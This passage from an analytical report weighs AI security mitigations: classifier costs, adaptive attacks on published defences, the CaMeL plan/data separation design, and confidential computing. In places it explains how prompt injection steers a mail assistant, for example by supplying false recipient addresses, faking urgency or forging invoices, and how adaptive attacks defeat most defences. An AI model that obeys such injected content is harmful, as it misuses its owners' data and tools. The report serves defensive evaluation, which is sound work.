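Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers are the best-documented case of a mitigation whose cost has fallen. They are models trained to recognise forbidden content from examples, which are generated from written rules about what the assistant may and may not discuss. Anthropic built them mainly to stop jailbreaks that seek help with chemical, biological and nuclear weapons.

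Sharma and colleagues' first prototype put protection ahead of everything else and refused about 44% of traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service. They then widened the list of permitted topics, adjusted the thresholds and used smaller classifiers. The improved version, with rules about chemical weapons only, added 23.7% to the cost of computing and 0.38 percentage points to the refusal rate. The refusal figure represents about 19 extra refusals in a sample of 5,000 conversations, so the true increase could plausibly be half as large or one and a half times as large. With rules covering a wider range of weapons, the same method wrongly refused about 1.74% of traffic, so the rate of wrongful refusals depended heavily on how much the company wanted to forbid.

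A year later, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, compared that design with three successors:

| System | Computing cost (first design = 100) | Share of real traffic refused | Refused per million |
|---|---|---|---|
| First design, with separate checks on questions and answers | 100 | 0.073% | 730 |
| One classifier that reads both together | 150 | 0.038% | 380 |
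| Small classifier first, larger one if needed | 27.8 | 0.036% | 360 |
| Probe first, classifier if needed | 3.5 | 0.050% | 500 |

Most of the saving comes from checking cheaply first. If the first check costs *k*₁ and passes a share *e* of requests to a second check costing *k*₂, the average cost is

*k* = *k*₁ + *ek*₂.

In the third design, the small classifier costs about a third as much as the large one and sends it about 10% of traffic, so the average cost is 0.33 + 0.10 = 0.43 of the large classifier's. The fourth design replaces the small classifier with a probe, a simple calculation on numbers that the main model has already produced while answering. The probe's cost is close to zero and it passes on about 5.5% of traffic, so the average falls to about 0.055, roughly an eighth of the third design's.

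The probe would be useless if it refused requests itself, because it would reject 55,000 in every million. It only refers those requests to a better classifier, so its mistakes use a little extra computing instead of frustrating users. A company could do the same with its mail assistant, using a fast filter to decide which messages need a slower check.

Some of the published comparisons make the improvement look larger than it was. Cunningham and colleagues report a 40-fold saving over the second design, but the saving over the first, which cost less, is about 29-fold. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, a summary for general readers, reports an 87% drop in refusals by comparing the new rate of 0.05% with the 0.38% from 2025. In the like-for-like comparison, refusals fell by about a third. The final design refuses 500 requests per million, compared with 360 for the third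 design. Anthropic accepted this small increase in return for much cheaper computing.

Anthropic estimates that the new system would add roughly 1% to the computing cost of one of its larger models, down from 23.7% for the first version. Its testers also found fewer serious ways past the new filter, so the saving did not come from weakening it. However, these are Anthropic's measurements of its own product. The probe also needs access to a model's internal workings, which customers who rent a model normally lack.

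Computing is also becoming cheaper for everybody. *The plunging price of thought* (Roodman, 2026), a report from the research group Epoch AI, estimates that the cost of reaching a given score on five benchmarks has fallen 13-fold a year since 2023. *The Price of Progress* (2025) gives a lower estimate of 5- to 10-fold a year. In one example from *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026), a score of 75% on a hard science test cost 30 cents a question in January 2025. Less than 18 months later, a newer model achieved roughly the same score for 0.04 cents, according to *The Price of Intelligence is Falling Rapidly* (Tabarrok, 2026).

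The $6,750 cost of Task Shield's extra computing would fall to about $520 after one year if prices dropped 13-fold a year, or to $1,350 if they dropped fivefold. Either way, a company that rejects a mitigation because of its computing cost should reconsider it within a year.

The company may not keep all of this saving. If it spends the money on a stronger model for both the assistant and the check, Task Shield will still roughly double the token bill. The benchmarks also cover mathematics, science and games, and a fixed score on them does not guarantee a fixed level of protection. Attackers can buy cheaper AI too, so the model that checks for attacks may have to improve every year to provide the same protection.

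Computing is getting cheaper, but the $70,000 that confirmation costs in employees' time will be about the same next year, and so will the cost of a wrongly blocked sale. These indirect costs will therefore make up more of the total. An organisation that can use either more computing or more of its employees' attention should increasingly choose computing.

### Costs that the tests leave out

Automated tests can count tokens and refusals, but they don't show how people respond. Ten of the 41 mitigations that Wang and colleagues reviewed rely on a person to write rules or approve actions. Wang and colleagues leave open how far users are willing and able to do this. Their tests could not answer the question because a script ran the agent, whereas a user may get bored or approve actions without reading them.

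Even Anthropic's figures from real traffic have this limitation. Cunningham and colleagues measured the final system in a shadow deployment, which normally means that the system judges real requests without acting on its judgements. This gives a realistic estimate of how many requests the classifiers would refuse, but not of how many users would have rephrased the question, given up or moved to a competitor, so *f* is known but *b* is not.

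An average refusal rate can hide a much higher rate for a few people. Sharma and colleagues found a more noticeable rise in wrong refusals for questions about chemistry. If 1% of requests concern chemistry and all the refusals fall on them, an overall refusal rate of 0.05% means that the filter refuses 5% of chemistry requests. A university might find this unacceptable, even though most of its staff would never notice the filter.

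Staff time is easier to estimate, but the studies leave it out. At three minutes each, reviewing the 1,009 requests blocked in the base-rate example would take about 50 hours. Staff also have to write the rules for a system such as Progent, update them whenever the agent gets a new tool, and explain to colleagues why their requests failed.

The cost of features that a company never builds is even harder to detect. Suppose it drops a plan to let the assistant pay routine invoices because no affordable mitigation would make this safe. If the feature would have saved $200,000 a year, that loss may be larger than everything the company spends on mitigations, but no test of the finished assistant would reveal it. The loss is partly a cost of the threat, however, and a better mitigation might allow the company to build the feature after all. The company should therefore count the features a mitigation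 makes possible as benefits, as well as counting those it removes as costs.

Users who work around an inconvenient mitigation can create a new risk. An employee whose assistant refuses to summarise a contract may paste it into a personal account on another AI service. If this happened after one in ten of the 1,000 wrong blocks, 100 documents a year would leave the company's control. An assessment should count that loss in the mitigation's effect on *p* and *H* as well as in its cost, and the loss could cancel out part of the protection.

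A company can measure some of this itself by turning a mitigation on for a random half of its staff. It can then compare how long tasks take, how many people abandon them, how quickly they approve messages and how often they use outside services. If the whole staff makes a million requests a year, a filter that wrongly blocks 0.1% of them would produce about 40 wrong blocks a month in that half. The security team could ask each person affected what they did next.

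## Whether a well-known mitigation is a well-founded one

Few companies will run a trial like this before choosing a mitigation. Most will look at what guidance recommends and what other companies use. Supporters of baselines treat this popularity as a reason to adopt a measure, but a developer that expects a capable attacker may see it as a drawback, because the attacker also knows about the measure.

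People do not always mean the same thing by "well known", which covers four separate claims:

- Many people have heard of the mitigation.
- Many organisations use it.
- People understand why it works and where it stops working.
- It has survived adaptive attacks, which people design with knowledge of the mitigation they face.

The share of businesses that know of a security scheme can differ from the share that are certified under it or have its controls in place. In the *Cyber security breaches survey 2025/2026* (DSIT and Home Office, 2026), 17% of UK businesses recognised Cyber Essentials, a government-backed certificate covering five areas of basic technical control, but only 5% held it. Yet 24% reported having controls in all five areas, so more businesses reported having the controls than had heard of the scheme.

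Use doesn't require understanding either. A company can switch on a supplier's attack detector without knowing how it decides what to block.

Prompt sandwiching, a common mitigation for prompt injection, is easy to understand but fails against attacks adapted to it. It repeats the user's request after the untrusted text to keep the model on the user's task. A standard set of old attacks succeeded as little as 1% of the time against prompt sandwiching or a similar method. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini et al., 2025) adapted attacks to the two methods, and these attacks succeeded more than 95% of the time against both.

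### What frequent recommendation shows

For *Mapping AI Risk Mitigations*, a team led from MIT counted what guidance recommends. The team chose 13 documents published between 2023 and 2025 by governments, standards bodies and research organisations. It extracted 831 mitigations and sorted all but 16 into 23 groups, including these:

| Group | Mitigations | Share of total | Documents (of 13) |
|---|---|---|---|
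| Testing and auditing | 127 | 15% | 12 |
| Risk management | 125 | 15% | 13 |
| Data governance | 57 | 7% | 7 |
| Model and infrastructure security | 32 | 4% | 11 |
| Staged deployment | 8 | 1% | 5 |

The team warns that how often a mitigation appears does not necessarily reflect its importance or how many organisations have adopted it. The team also did not assess effectiveness or cost. The scan therefore supports none of the four claims directly, though people have probably heard of measures that appear repeatedly in official guidance.

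The counts also depend on how each document divides up its advice. Two of the 13 documents, one from NIST and one from the UK government, supply 373 of the 831 mitigations, or 45%. If either splits one piece of advice into ten steps, that advice counts ten times. Counting documents instead of mitigations changes the order. Data governance has almost twice as many mitigations as model and infrastructure security but appears in fewer documents, seven compared with eleven.

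Even agreement among documents may be weaker evidence than it looks. The team found some of them by following references in others, so a recommendation may have passed from one document to the next without anyone testing it again.

The group names are broad as well. Testing and auditing includes outside audits, standard benchmarks, rewards for reporting flaws, and red teaming, in which people attack a system to find its weaknesses. A company that once ran a list of old attacks against its mail assistant could truthfully say it tests for security. An earlier write-up of *Mapping AI Risk Mitigations* similarly warns that almost any action an organisation takes against AI risks could be described as risk management.

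Specialists can be unsure what a common term covers. All 13 documents in the MIT scan refer to risk management. But when Schuett and colleagues asked experts in 2023 about 50 safety practices for advanced AI, 26% answered "I don't know" about enterprise risk management, the highest share for any practice. The researchers concluded that many respondents did not know what it was or how it worked.

### What practitioners know

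Early studies found that practitioners knew little about attacks on AI. Kumar and colleagues interviewed people at 28 organisations for *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2020) and concluded that practitioners lacked the means to prevent, detect and respond to attacks on machine-learning systems. Later interview studies, summarised in *Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia* (Kakkad, Chung and colleagues, 2026), suggest some reasons. Bieringer and colleagues found that practitioners at small companies often confused attacks on machine learning with ordinary security problems. Mink and colleagues interviewed 21 people and found that a key obstacle was a lack of exposure to such attacks and the related tools.

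In *Machine Learning Security in Industry*, Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2022) surveyed 139 practitioners. Of these, 82% reported knowledge of machine learning, 34.5% of security and 28.7% of attacks on machine learning. Only 17.3% reported all three. These figures are probably too high for practitioners in general, because respondents rated themselves and some people who declined to take part felt they did not know enough.

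Grosse and colleagues also examined how many types of mitigation each organisation had, such as documentation, fail-safe plans and incident response. The number was related to whether respondents had already seen somebody get round their AI systems, how likely they thought an attack was, and how long their organisation had used AI, but not to the organisation's size. If organisations add mitigations after a scare, a measure can spread without anybody checking that it works.

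Security training may matter more than experience with AI, but the evidence is slight. In a survey of 12 professionals, Kakkad and colleagues found that concern about attacks on machine learning was associated with a background in security but not with a background in machine learning. One of the two tests for security gave a p-value of 0.035, just below the usual cut-off of 0.05, and one of the tests for machine learning gave 0.056, just above it. With only 12 people, a single different answer could have moved either result across the cut-off.

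More recent surveys show greater awareness. In the World Economic Forum's *Global Cybersecurity Outlook 2026* (2026), 64% of respondents said their organisation had a process for assessing the security of AI tools before deploying them, up from 37% a year earlier. Roughly a third had no process. The 64% consists of 40% whose organisations review tools periodically and 24% whose organisations review them only once, although a single review soon becomes outdated.

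DSIT and the Home Office found a much lower figure in the UK. Among businesses that were using, adopting or considering AI, 24% had practices or processes for managing its security risks. A third had no plans to introduce any, according to Alston Privacy's summary of the results.

The two surveys differed in their questions and respondents. AB magazine's *Companies strengthen cyber defences* describes the World Economic Forum's respondents as 804 senior executives, academics, and civil-society and public-sector leaders in 92 countries. The UK sample represents businesses of all sizes, most of them very small, so its figure is the better guide to a typical small firm, although the 24% is a share of a group that includes businesses only thinking about AI. Neither figure shows which mitigations an organisation chose or whether they worked.

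Awareness of AI security risks also seems to be more common than confidence in managing them. Cloud Security Alliance's *Governance Maturity Is Strongest Predictor of AI Readiness and Responsible Innovation* (2025) reports that 70% of the 300 IT and security professionals surveyed considered their leaders at least moderately aware of AI's security implications, but 73% were neutral or unconfident about their organisation's ability to carry out a security strategy. Google paid for the survey and helped write the questions.

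The Cloud Security Alliance also infers that companies overlook threats specific to AI, because 52% of respondents named data exposure as their top concern and only 10% named data poisoning. That inference is doubtful because a company that rents its model has little control over the training data, and prompt injection can itself expose data. Many of the 52% may therefore have their priorities right.

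Some organisations use security measures that they do not believe are effective. TechInformed's *AI security plans outpace enterprise controls, report finds* describes a survey by the security vendor Check Point, in which only 22% of respondents rated their current web application firewalls effective against prompt injection. These firewalls inspect traffic to websites for signs of known attacks. Check Point has an interest in finding existing tools inadequate, but the result is plausible because a malicious instruction in plain English may not contain such signs. Antivirus software misses these instructions for the same reason.

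### Results against adaptive attackers

Nasr and colleagues, including researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, tested 12 recently published mitigations for jailbreaks and prompt injection. Most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero. Adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the mitigations, and none of the 12 proved robust.

The original tests produced such low rates because they mainly used fixed lists of old attacks or general-purpose automated attacks run with little computing power. Wang and colleagues found the same problem in their review of prompt injection. Of the 37 attack papers they collected, 14 automated the search for effective wording, yet researchers still tested mitigations mainly against simple hand-written attacks. Wang and colleagues call the result a "false sense of security".

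Berghoff and colleagues had already observed in 2020 that adaptive attackers might get round any single AI-specific defence published up to then, and concluded that organisations had to combine measures at several levels. Some researchers now design defences against such attackers from the start. *SecOPD* (2026), for example, is a training method aimed at adaptive prompt injection.

A company should not simply enter 90% as the chance that an attack on its own system will succeed, because Nasr and colleagues allowed themselves ample computing power and chose the attack they thought most likely to defeat each mitigation. They wanted to know if the mitigations could be relied on, not how much effort it took to break them. Ji, Wang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Taxonomy, Evaluation and Exploitation of IPI-Centric LLM Agent Defense Frameworks* that real attackers usually have limited computing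 power and know little about the system they are attacking, so they consider it reasonable to test mitigations mainly against standard attacks.

But Ji and colleagues also designed three adaptive attacks, which raised success rates against some mitigations by up to four or five times. They acknowledge that attackers who learn enough about a defence's core mechanisms can easily get round it. The disagreement is therefore about how many attackers will adapt.

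Even a few can account for most of the loss. Suppose the mail assistant faces 1,000 attacks a year, all of which would succeed without protection. Attackers copy 990 of them from old examples and tailor the other ten to the company. A mitigation stops 99% of the copied attacks and 5% of the tailored ones:

| | Copied attacks | Tailored attacks | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number | 990 | 10 | 1,000 |
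| Successes with the mitigation | 9.9 | 9.5 | 19.4 |
| Loss from each success | $100 | $50,000 | – |
| Expected loss without the mitigation | $99,000 | $500,000 | $599,000 |
| Expected loss with the mitigation | $990 | $475,000 | $475,990 |

The mitigation prevents 98% of successful attacks but only $123,000 of the expected loss, about a fifth. It may still be worth buying if it is cheap, but the company would be wrong to conclude that it had dealt with prompt injection. Tailored attacks may also become more common as AI makes them cheaper to produce.

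Some simple measures do work. Deep, Emmons and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models*, hid secrets in the instructions given to models and built an automated attacker that improved over hundreds of rounds. They tested nine defence configurations with more than 20,000 attacks. Every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. The only defence that did not fail was a check in separate application code, which applied fixed rules to each answer before the user saw it. It allowed no leaks in 15,000 attacks.

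Zero leaks would put the true leak rate below about 0.02% if those attacks had been independent, but the attacker learned from earlier attempts. A different attacker might find a weakness that this one missed. The task also suited fixed rules, since a developer who puts a secret in a model's instructions knows what to look for in the answers. The mail assistant handles confidential facts that nobody has listed in advance, so a fixed rule cannot recognise them all. Most of the researchers work for Swept AI, whose product the paper recommends for verifying such defences, so replication by another group would be valuable.

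The output check held, even though checks of this type are well known, because it did not depend on the model's judgement. When a supplier quotes a low attack success rate, a buyer should ask who did the testing, when, whether the testers knew how the mitigation worked, and how many attempts they had.

### Publicity and Kerckhoffs's principle

One objection to well-known mitigations is that publicity helps attackers. Somebody who knows which filter a company uses can practise getting past it before sending the company anything. On this view, the company would do better with an unusual filter that it keeps secret.

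In 1883, the cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs argued that a military cipher should remain safe even if the enemy obtained its design. Only the key, a small piece of information that users can easily change, should have to stay secret. This is now a standard principle in security, and Nasr and colleagues apply it to AI by assuming that the attacker knows the design of a defence.

Kerckhoffs's reasoning applies well to commercial AI products, because their designs are hard to hide. An attacker can read the documentation, talk to former employees, or buy a subscription and experiment on a private account. A company can replace a leaked password within minutes, but if the design of its filter leaks, it may need a new filter. Suppose a secret filter stops 80% of attacks until its design leaks and 10% afterwards. If the leak comes three months into the year and attacks arrive evenly, the filter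 stops 27.5% of attacks over the year. The company may not notice the leak, in which case it will go on expecting 80%.

Kerckhoffs's principle allows a company to keep its filter's settings private, which costs almost nothing. The company can still test the filter with people who know the settings, so that it does not rely on any extra protection from secrecy.

Some AI mitigations include something like a key. Ji and colleagues describe designs that separate trusted from untrusted text with markers that change unpredictably, so outsiders cannot easily imitate them. But a secret marker does not guarantee that the model will ignore a command in the text it marks as untrusted. With a good cipher, by contrast, reading a message without the key would take more computing power than anyone has. Nasr and colleagues point out that a defence offers no comparable protection if a cluster of processors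 can break it in a day.

Wide use may weaken a mitigation more than publicity does. Suppose it costs $10,000 to find a way past a filter, and each company attacked yields $2,000. If only one company uses the filter, the attacker loses $8,000. If 100 companies use it and the same attack works on all of them, the attacker gains $190,000. A weak filter might therefore last longer while few companies use it, but this does not help against an attacker who wants one particular company's data.

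Publishing a mitigation also lets outsiders test it. Nasr and colleagues could test the 12 mitigations because researchers had described them publicly. A supplier's secret filter was not among the failures, but only because it was not tested. If two filters look equally good, a buyer has more reason to trust the one that skilled outsiders have tried and failed to break.

### The case for familiarity

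Supporters of baselines expect staff to make fewer mistakes with familiar measures. Such measures may also be easier to staff and quicker to repair, and these advantages could outweigh a weaker design. If a familiar measure removes 50% of the risk when set up correctly and none otherwise, and staff set it up correctly 95% of the time, it removes 47.5% of the risk on average. A new measure that removes 80% when set up correctly and none otherwise is better only if staff get it right more than about 59% of the time.

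Evidence on configuration errors is thin. A practitioner surveyed by Grosse and colleagues described a model whose loss of accuracy resembled data poisoning but was caused by a badly configured filter. The World Economic Forum lists misconfiguration among the risks of poorly implemented AI security tools. Ji and colleagues found a previously unknown vulnerability in a framework, caused by incomplete isolation of malicious text. Errors happen even in systems built by specialists, but none of these studies compared error rates for familiar and unfamiliar measures.

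Familiarity can also mislead staff who use an old tool for a new purpose. In Check Point's survey, 71% reported more false alarms from their web application firewalls. People who have run such a firewall for years may know how to configure it for a website but have no good way to adjust it for an AI assistant.

The argument about staff has better support. In the sample surveyed by Grosse and colleagues, twice as many people reported knowledge of security as reported knowledge of all three of security, machine learning and attacks on machine learning. More people can therefore run a measure that needs only ordinary security skills. DSIT and the Home Office found that 73% of UK businesses restricted administrator rights, so many firms already have somebody, on staff or at an outside provider, who can manage permissions. That person could probably limit what the mail assistant's account can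 open, but might not be able to check a two-model rebuild.

Training could reduce this advantage. Kakkad and colleagues built two hands-on exercises about attacks on AI. They found that the exercises interested students, but did not test whether those students could later secure a real system, which matters more to an employer.

The evidence on faster repair is discouraging. Installing security updates is among the most familiar measures, but only 34% of UK businesses have a policy of doing so within 14 days. A Cloud Security Alliance post reports data from the security company Orca on more than 1,200 organisations in the second quarter of 2026. Among organisations deploying AI software packages, 81% had at least one known vulnerability, and 99.9% of alerts about AI vulnerabilities with an available fix remained unpatched.

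The 99.9% figure needs caution because it counts alerts rather than organisations, so one neglected package installed on 1,000 machines could produce 1,000 alerts. The count may also leave out successful repairs if Orca closes an alert once somebody installs the fix. Still, a popular product may get fixes sooner because more people report its flaws, but those fixes don't help customers who never install them.

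How quickly a mitigation can be repaired also depends on how it works and who controls it. A programmer can correct a fixed rule in an afternoon, but fixing a trained detector that misses a new attack may require collecting examples, retraining and testing again. If the mail assistant is a rented service, the supplier can fix a flaw for every customer at once, but a customer who finds the flaw first has to wait for the supplier.

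## What is technically feasible, and for whom

Whether a mitigation is feasible depends on who wants to use it and when. A company that rents its mail assistant cannot rebuild it around two models, but the supplier can, and a measure that nobody could deploy two years ago may now be on sale. People who rank mitigations by cost or rely on baselines drop the ones they cannot deploy, while people who start by considering the attacker try to remove the obstacle. Trying to remove a permanent obstacle wastes money, but it is a mistake to drop a mitigation for good because of a temporary one.

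The table applies the four grades of feasibility to five mitigations as of December 2026. "Here" means a company with an ordinary budget, such as the one with the mail assistant.

| Mitigation | Possible in principle | Demonstrated | Deployable here | Deployable at scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preventing all prompt injection | Unknown | No | No | No |
| Limiting what an injected assistant can do | Yes | Yes | If the company controls the assistant's permissions | Yes |
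| Separating the plan from untrusted data | Yes | Yes | If the company can rebuild the assistant | Only for tasks it can plan in advance |
| Confidential computing | Yes | Yes | With recent hardware | On single machines, but harder across several |
| Running a language model on encrypted data | Yes | For small models | Too slow for live use | No |

### Preventing prompt injection

A language model receives its developer's instructions, the user's request and any text it has fetched as a single sequence of tokens. *Prompt Injection Remains Unsolved, OWASP Researcher Warns* (Poireault, 2026) reports a talk by Ariel Fogel, a Pillar Security researcher and OWASP contributor. Fogel called prompt injection an unsolved architectural problem because nothing reliably gives different parts of the sequence different privileges.

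Developers can put markers around outside text to separate it from their instructions, but the model processes the markers as more tokens. Wang and colleagues explain that an injected command competes with the developer's instructions for the model's attention and can receive more of it. In ordinary computing, hardware can enforce this kind of separation. For example, David C notes that some ARM processors tag each piece of memory with its purpose. He describes attack detectors, markers and special training as attempts to impose a similar distinction on a technology that has none.

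Prevention may still be possible. Fogel allows that future models, or the software around them, could enforce the separation between data and instructions, though David C is more pessimistic. Even a model that never mistook data for instructions could act on false information. If a forged invoice gives a thief's account number, an assistant can copy the number correctly and still send the payment to the thief.

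Limiting the harm is easier. An attacker can word a command in endless ways, but a mail assistant may have only a dozen tools, and its developer can set a permission for each. David C compares the model to a "confused deputy", a program tricked into misusing its privileges by someone who has fewer. Programmers can fix an ordinary confused deputy, but he considers language models inherently confusable. Designers should therefore assume that, in the worst case, an attacker has direct access to every tool the model can use.

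He recommends a simple rule from an online discussion between the developers Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista: while a model is processing somebody's text, it should have no more privileges than that person. Under this rule, a mail assistant reading an outsider's message could not search the company's files or send mail.

Willison also warns against combining three properties in one agent: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and the ability to communicate externally. Meta's "rule of two" allows an agent at most two of them in any session without human approval. The mail assistant has all three. If it could not contact outsiders, an injection could not make it send them documents, but could still make it delete a message or mislead the employee. According to Poireault, Fogel considers these rules helpful but incomplete, since researchers have shown attacks that need only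 two of the properties.

Badly designed limits can fail too. In some attacks Fogel described, a list of pre-approved commands helped the attacker because it already contained every command they needed. In others, the agent's output changed the boundaries meant to contain it. A company should keep such lists short and store them where the assistant cannot edit them. It should also watch for failed tool calls, because David C expects attackers to need several attempts. Fogel says attacks can unfold within minutes or hours, so a weekly log review would usually be too late.

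Some systems cannot tolerate the risk that remains after mitigation, and David C suggests not using a language model in them at all. If one fraudulent payment could bankrupt a company, the company should leave payments to ordinary software and have a person approve them.

### Separating the plan from untrusted data

The best-known attempt to prevent injections from changing an agent's actions is CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues at Google and ETH Zurich published in 2025. It extends the two-model design on the mail assistant's list. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, describe how it works and propose an addition. Suppose an employee asks the assistant to find Bob's address in some messages and tell him that a meeting is at 3 pm:

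1. A privileged model reads only the employee's request. It writes a plan as a short program in a restricted form of the Python language: read the messages, extract Bob's address, send him the text.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program line by line and makes all the tool calls.
3. To extract the address, the interpreter gives the messages to a quarantined model that has no tools. This model returns a value of the type the plan asked for, in this case an email address.
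4. The interpreter stores the address as a variable and tags it with its source and the people allowed to read it.
5. Before each tool call, the interpreter runs a policy, a small piece of code that checks the tool, the inputs and their tags. The policy then allows or blocks the call.

An injected message can therefore change the value of a variable, but it cannot add a step to the plan or choose a different tool. This holds no matter how the attacker words the message, because the model that writes the plan never receives it.

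The values are less well protected. An attacker could still replace Bob's address with another. A policy that only accepts recipients from a trusted source would block the message, but it would also block the genuine address if that came from an untrusted message. The company has to decide which sources to trust, and a careless policy will let the false address through. If the plan contains a condition, such as replying only to urgent mail, an attacker can also make a message look urgent to influence which branch the interpreter follows.

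CaMeL's interpreter is another possible weakness. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) points out that even restricted Python has features that make programs hard to analyse in advance and prevent strong guarantees about where information flows. But CaMeL does not need access to a model's internals, so a company that writes its own assistant can use CaMeL with a rented model.

CaMeL's main restriction is on tasks whose next step depends on what the agent reads. Wang and colleagues identify five types:

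| Task | Example for the mail assistant | What an attacker may try | Can CaMeL plan it in advance? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Using a named tool | Read an invitation, then open the calendar | Switch to another tool | Yes |
| Filling in a value | Reply to an address given in a message | Supply a false address | Yes, if the policy accepts the value |
| Following a condition | Tell the team if a meeting has moved | Falsely claim that it has moved | Yes, if the plan covers both outcomes |
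| Making a calculation | Find the lowest of several quotes | Distort the comparison | Yes |
| Following delegated instructions | Do what the building manager's message asks | Add a harmful instruction | No |

Wang and colleagues classify CaMeL as suitable only for tasks that the user's request fully specifies. This seems too strict, since the plan for contacting Bob fills in a value from a message. The obstacle is delegation, because the privileged model cannot plan the steps in the building manager's message without reading them, and reading them would remove the protection.

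The employee can get round this by reading the message and copying its instructions into a new request. But CaMeL then treats the copied text as trusted, so any malicious line the employee overlooks can become part of the plan. Copying is also impractical for an agent that needs such instructions all the time.

Mitigations that allow such tasks also have weaknesses. Progent and Melon, two of those that Wang and colleagues tested, almost eliminated attacks that switched tools or abused delegated instructions. But they did little against false values, false conditions and distorted calculations, because they check whether an action is permissible, not whether the reasoning behind it is sound.

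Some of CaMeL's limits are probably temporary. In a test by Nikolaou and colleagues, it completed 49 of 97 tasks with a small Anthropic model and no attacker. In 22 cases, CaMeL and the extended version both allowed a plan that did not do what the user wanted. A stronger model would probably do better on these. In another 17, both blocked the plan for breaking a security rule. A better model might find a permissible plan for some of these tasks, but for the rest the company would have to relax the rule or not use the system for them.

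The extension, CaMeLoT, checks the plan before the interpreter runs any of it. It converts the plan into a map of possible steps and searches for a path that breaks a rule. If it finds one, it gives that path to the privileged model to help it repair the plan. CaMeLoT could check 22 of CaMeL's 28 security policies. The other six depended on facts available only during the task. CaMeLoT also caught all seven plans that Nikolaou and colleagues deliberately made unsafe, such as one that isolated a computer without approval, while a simplified version of CaMeL caught one. The researchers chose rules that CaMeL could not easily express, so the comparison shows what CaMeLoT adds but does not measure how often CaMeL fails.

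### Running a model in protected hardware

Confidential computing has become feasible for many organisations within two years. RAND judged in 2024 that it was not ready for production use with AI, but recent Nvidia processors support it and two teams have now measured its cost.

The main processor runs the model's software in a confidential virtual machine and encrypts that machine's memory with a key the operator does not have. The hardware also encrypts data sent to the graphics processors (GPUs), which do most of the computing, and, in newer systems, data sent between GPUs. Before a developer releases any weights to the machine, the hardware provides a signed record of the software it has loaded, which the developer can check (attestation).

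*Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) compares one machine's performance with confidential computing on and off. *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (Wang, Waqas and Smith, 2026) makes a similar comparison on an older GPU in the cloud.

| Setup | Effect of the protection |
|---|---|
| One B200 GPU, tuned software | Under 1% less output |
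| One B200 GPU, standard software | 35–39% less output |
| Eight B200 GPUs, tuned, long answers | About 3% less output |
| Eight B200 GPUs, tuned, short answers | About 14% less output |
| Training on eight B200 GPUs, best settings | 10–13% slower |
| One H100 GPU, fixed rate of requests | 15–18% less output, 22–28% longer wait for the first token |

Wang, Waqas and Smith report H100 losses of 17.7% and 21.1%. They divided the lost output by the lower, protected output, so these percentages are the extra capacity a company needs to make up the loss. A service that runs on ten unprotected H100s would need about twelve protected ones.

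Most of the performance loss on a single B200 came from software. Each command to the GPU takes longer to send under encryption, and generating one token can require many commands. In a synthetic test with 181 commands per step, the protection lengthened each step from 2.6 to 6.4 milliseconds. When the software bundled the commands, the step took 2.6 milliseconds with protection and 2.5 without. A company that tested only the standard software could reject confidential computing because of a slowdown it could have fixed. Asad and Grunseid work for Confidential.ai, which has an interest in reporting low overhead, so a buyer should repeat the test on its own workload.

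The slowdown at larger scale is unknown because both teams used single machines. With the protection on, a network card can no longer read a GPU's memory directly, so data travelling between machines must take a slower route through the main processors. Asad and Grunseid did not measure the effect of this route, so a developer that trains a model on thousands of GPUs cannot assume a slowdown of 10–13%. The experts consulted by Gekker and colleagues in 2026 still listed confidential computing as work to be done, along with a tamper-resistant hardware module for model weights, which came eighth in importance.

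### What the hardware leaves exposed

Neither benchmark tested whether the protection works. Asad and Grunseid assumed the guarantee holds, and Wang, Waqas and Smith ran their tests without Secure Boot, which checks the software that starts the machine.

Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2025), in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, examined the security of Nvidia's system on the H100. Nvidia publishes only overviews of many parts, so they had to reconstruct the design from patents, open-source drivers and intercepted communications. They identified several limits:

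- The GPU needs data and weights in unencrypted form in its own memory. Asad and Grunseid describe them as encrypted there too, but Gu and colleagues explain that a GPU cannot otherwise compute with them.
- An attacker who takes over the confidential virtual machine undermines the GPU's protection as well. Researchers have found a number of flaws in the AMD and Intel technology behind these machines.
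- The system does not guarantee availability, so an operator can shut it down at any time.
- Nvidia's threat model excludes sophisticated physical attacks, such as opening the chip to probe its memory. Gu and colleagues consider these difficult and likely to destroy the chip.

Other physical attacks are easier. In October 2025, researchers from Georgia Tech and Purdue University published TEE.fail, an attack that uses a device placed between a processor and its memory. SecurityWeek quotes them as saying that it also breaks attestation for Nvidia's GPUs, because the GPUs rely on the confidential virtual machine as their anchor of trust. Intel (2025) responded that its protection still does not cover such attacks.

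Confidential computing therefore protects well against a curious cloud administrator, but poorly against a spy who can get into the building. A developer that expects such a spy also needs guards, locked equipment and vetted staff. Confidential computing would not protect the mail assistant from prompt injection, because a malicious message would reach the model inside the protected machine like any other message.

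### Computing on encrypted data

With fully homomorphic encryption, users don't have to trust the hardware with their prompts. The user encrypts the prompt, the server computes on it without decrypting it, and only the user can read the result. However, Slashdot's *Intel Demos Chip To Compute With Encrypted Data* quotes an IEEE Spectrum estimate that such computing can take thousands or even tens of thousands of times longer than normal.

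*An Open-Source End-to-End FHE Implementation* (Fan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) explains why running a language model on encrypted data is slow. The encryption packs many numbers into one large mathematical object, and a server can only add, multiply or rotate these objects. A language model also needs operations such as division and exponentials, so the server has to approximate them with long series of additions and multiplications. Each encrypted object supports a limited number of multiplications before the server has to refresh it, which is slow.

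Their system took 366 seconds to process a prompt of 128 tokens, roughly 100 words, with a small Meta model on one H100. Two months later, *TurboFHE* (You, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reported 94.5 seconds for a prompt of the same length on one H100 and 25.3 seconds on eight. Generating the reply takes even longer. *Cachemir* (2026) reports 1.61 minutes per token with the same Meta model, so a 200-token reply would take more than five hours.

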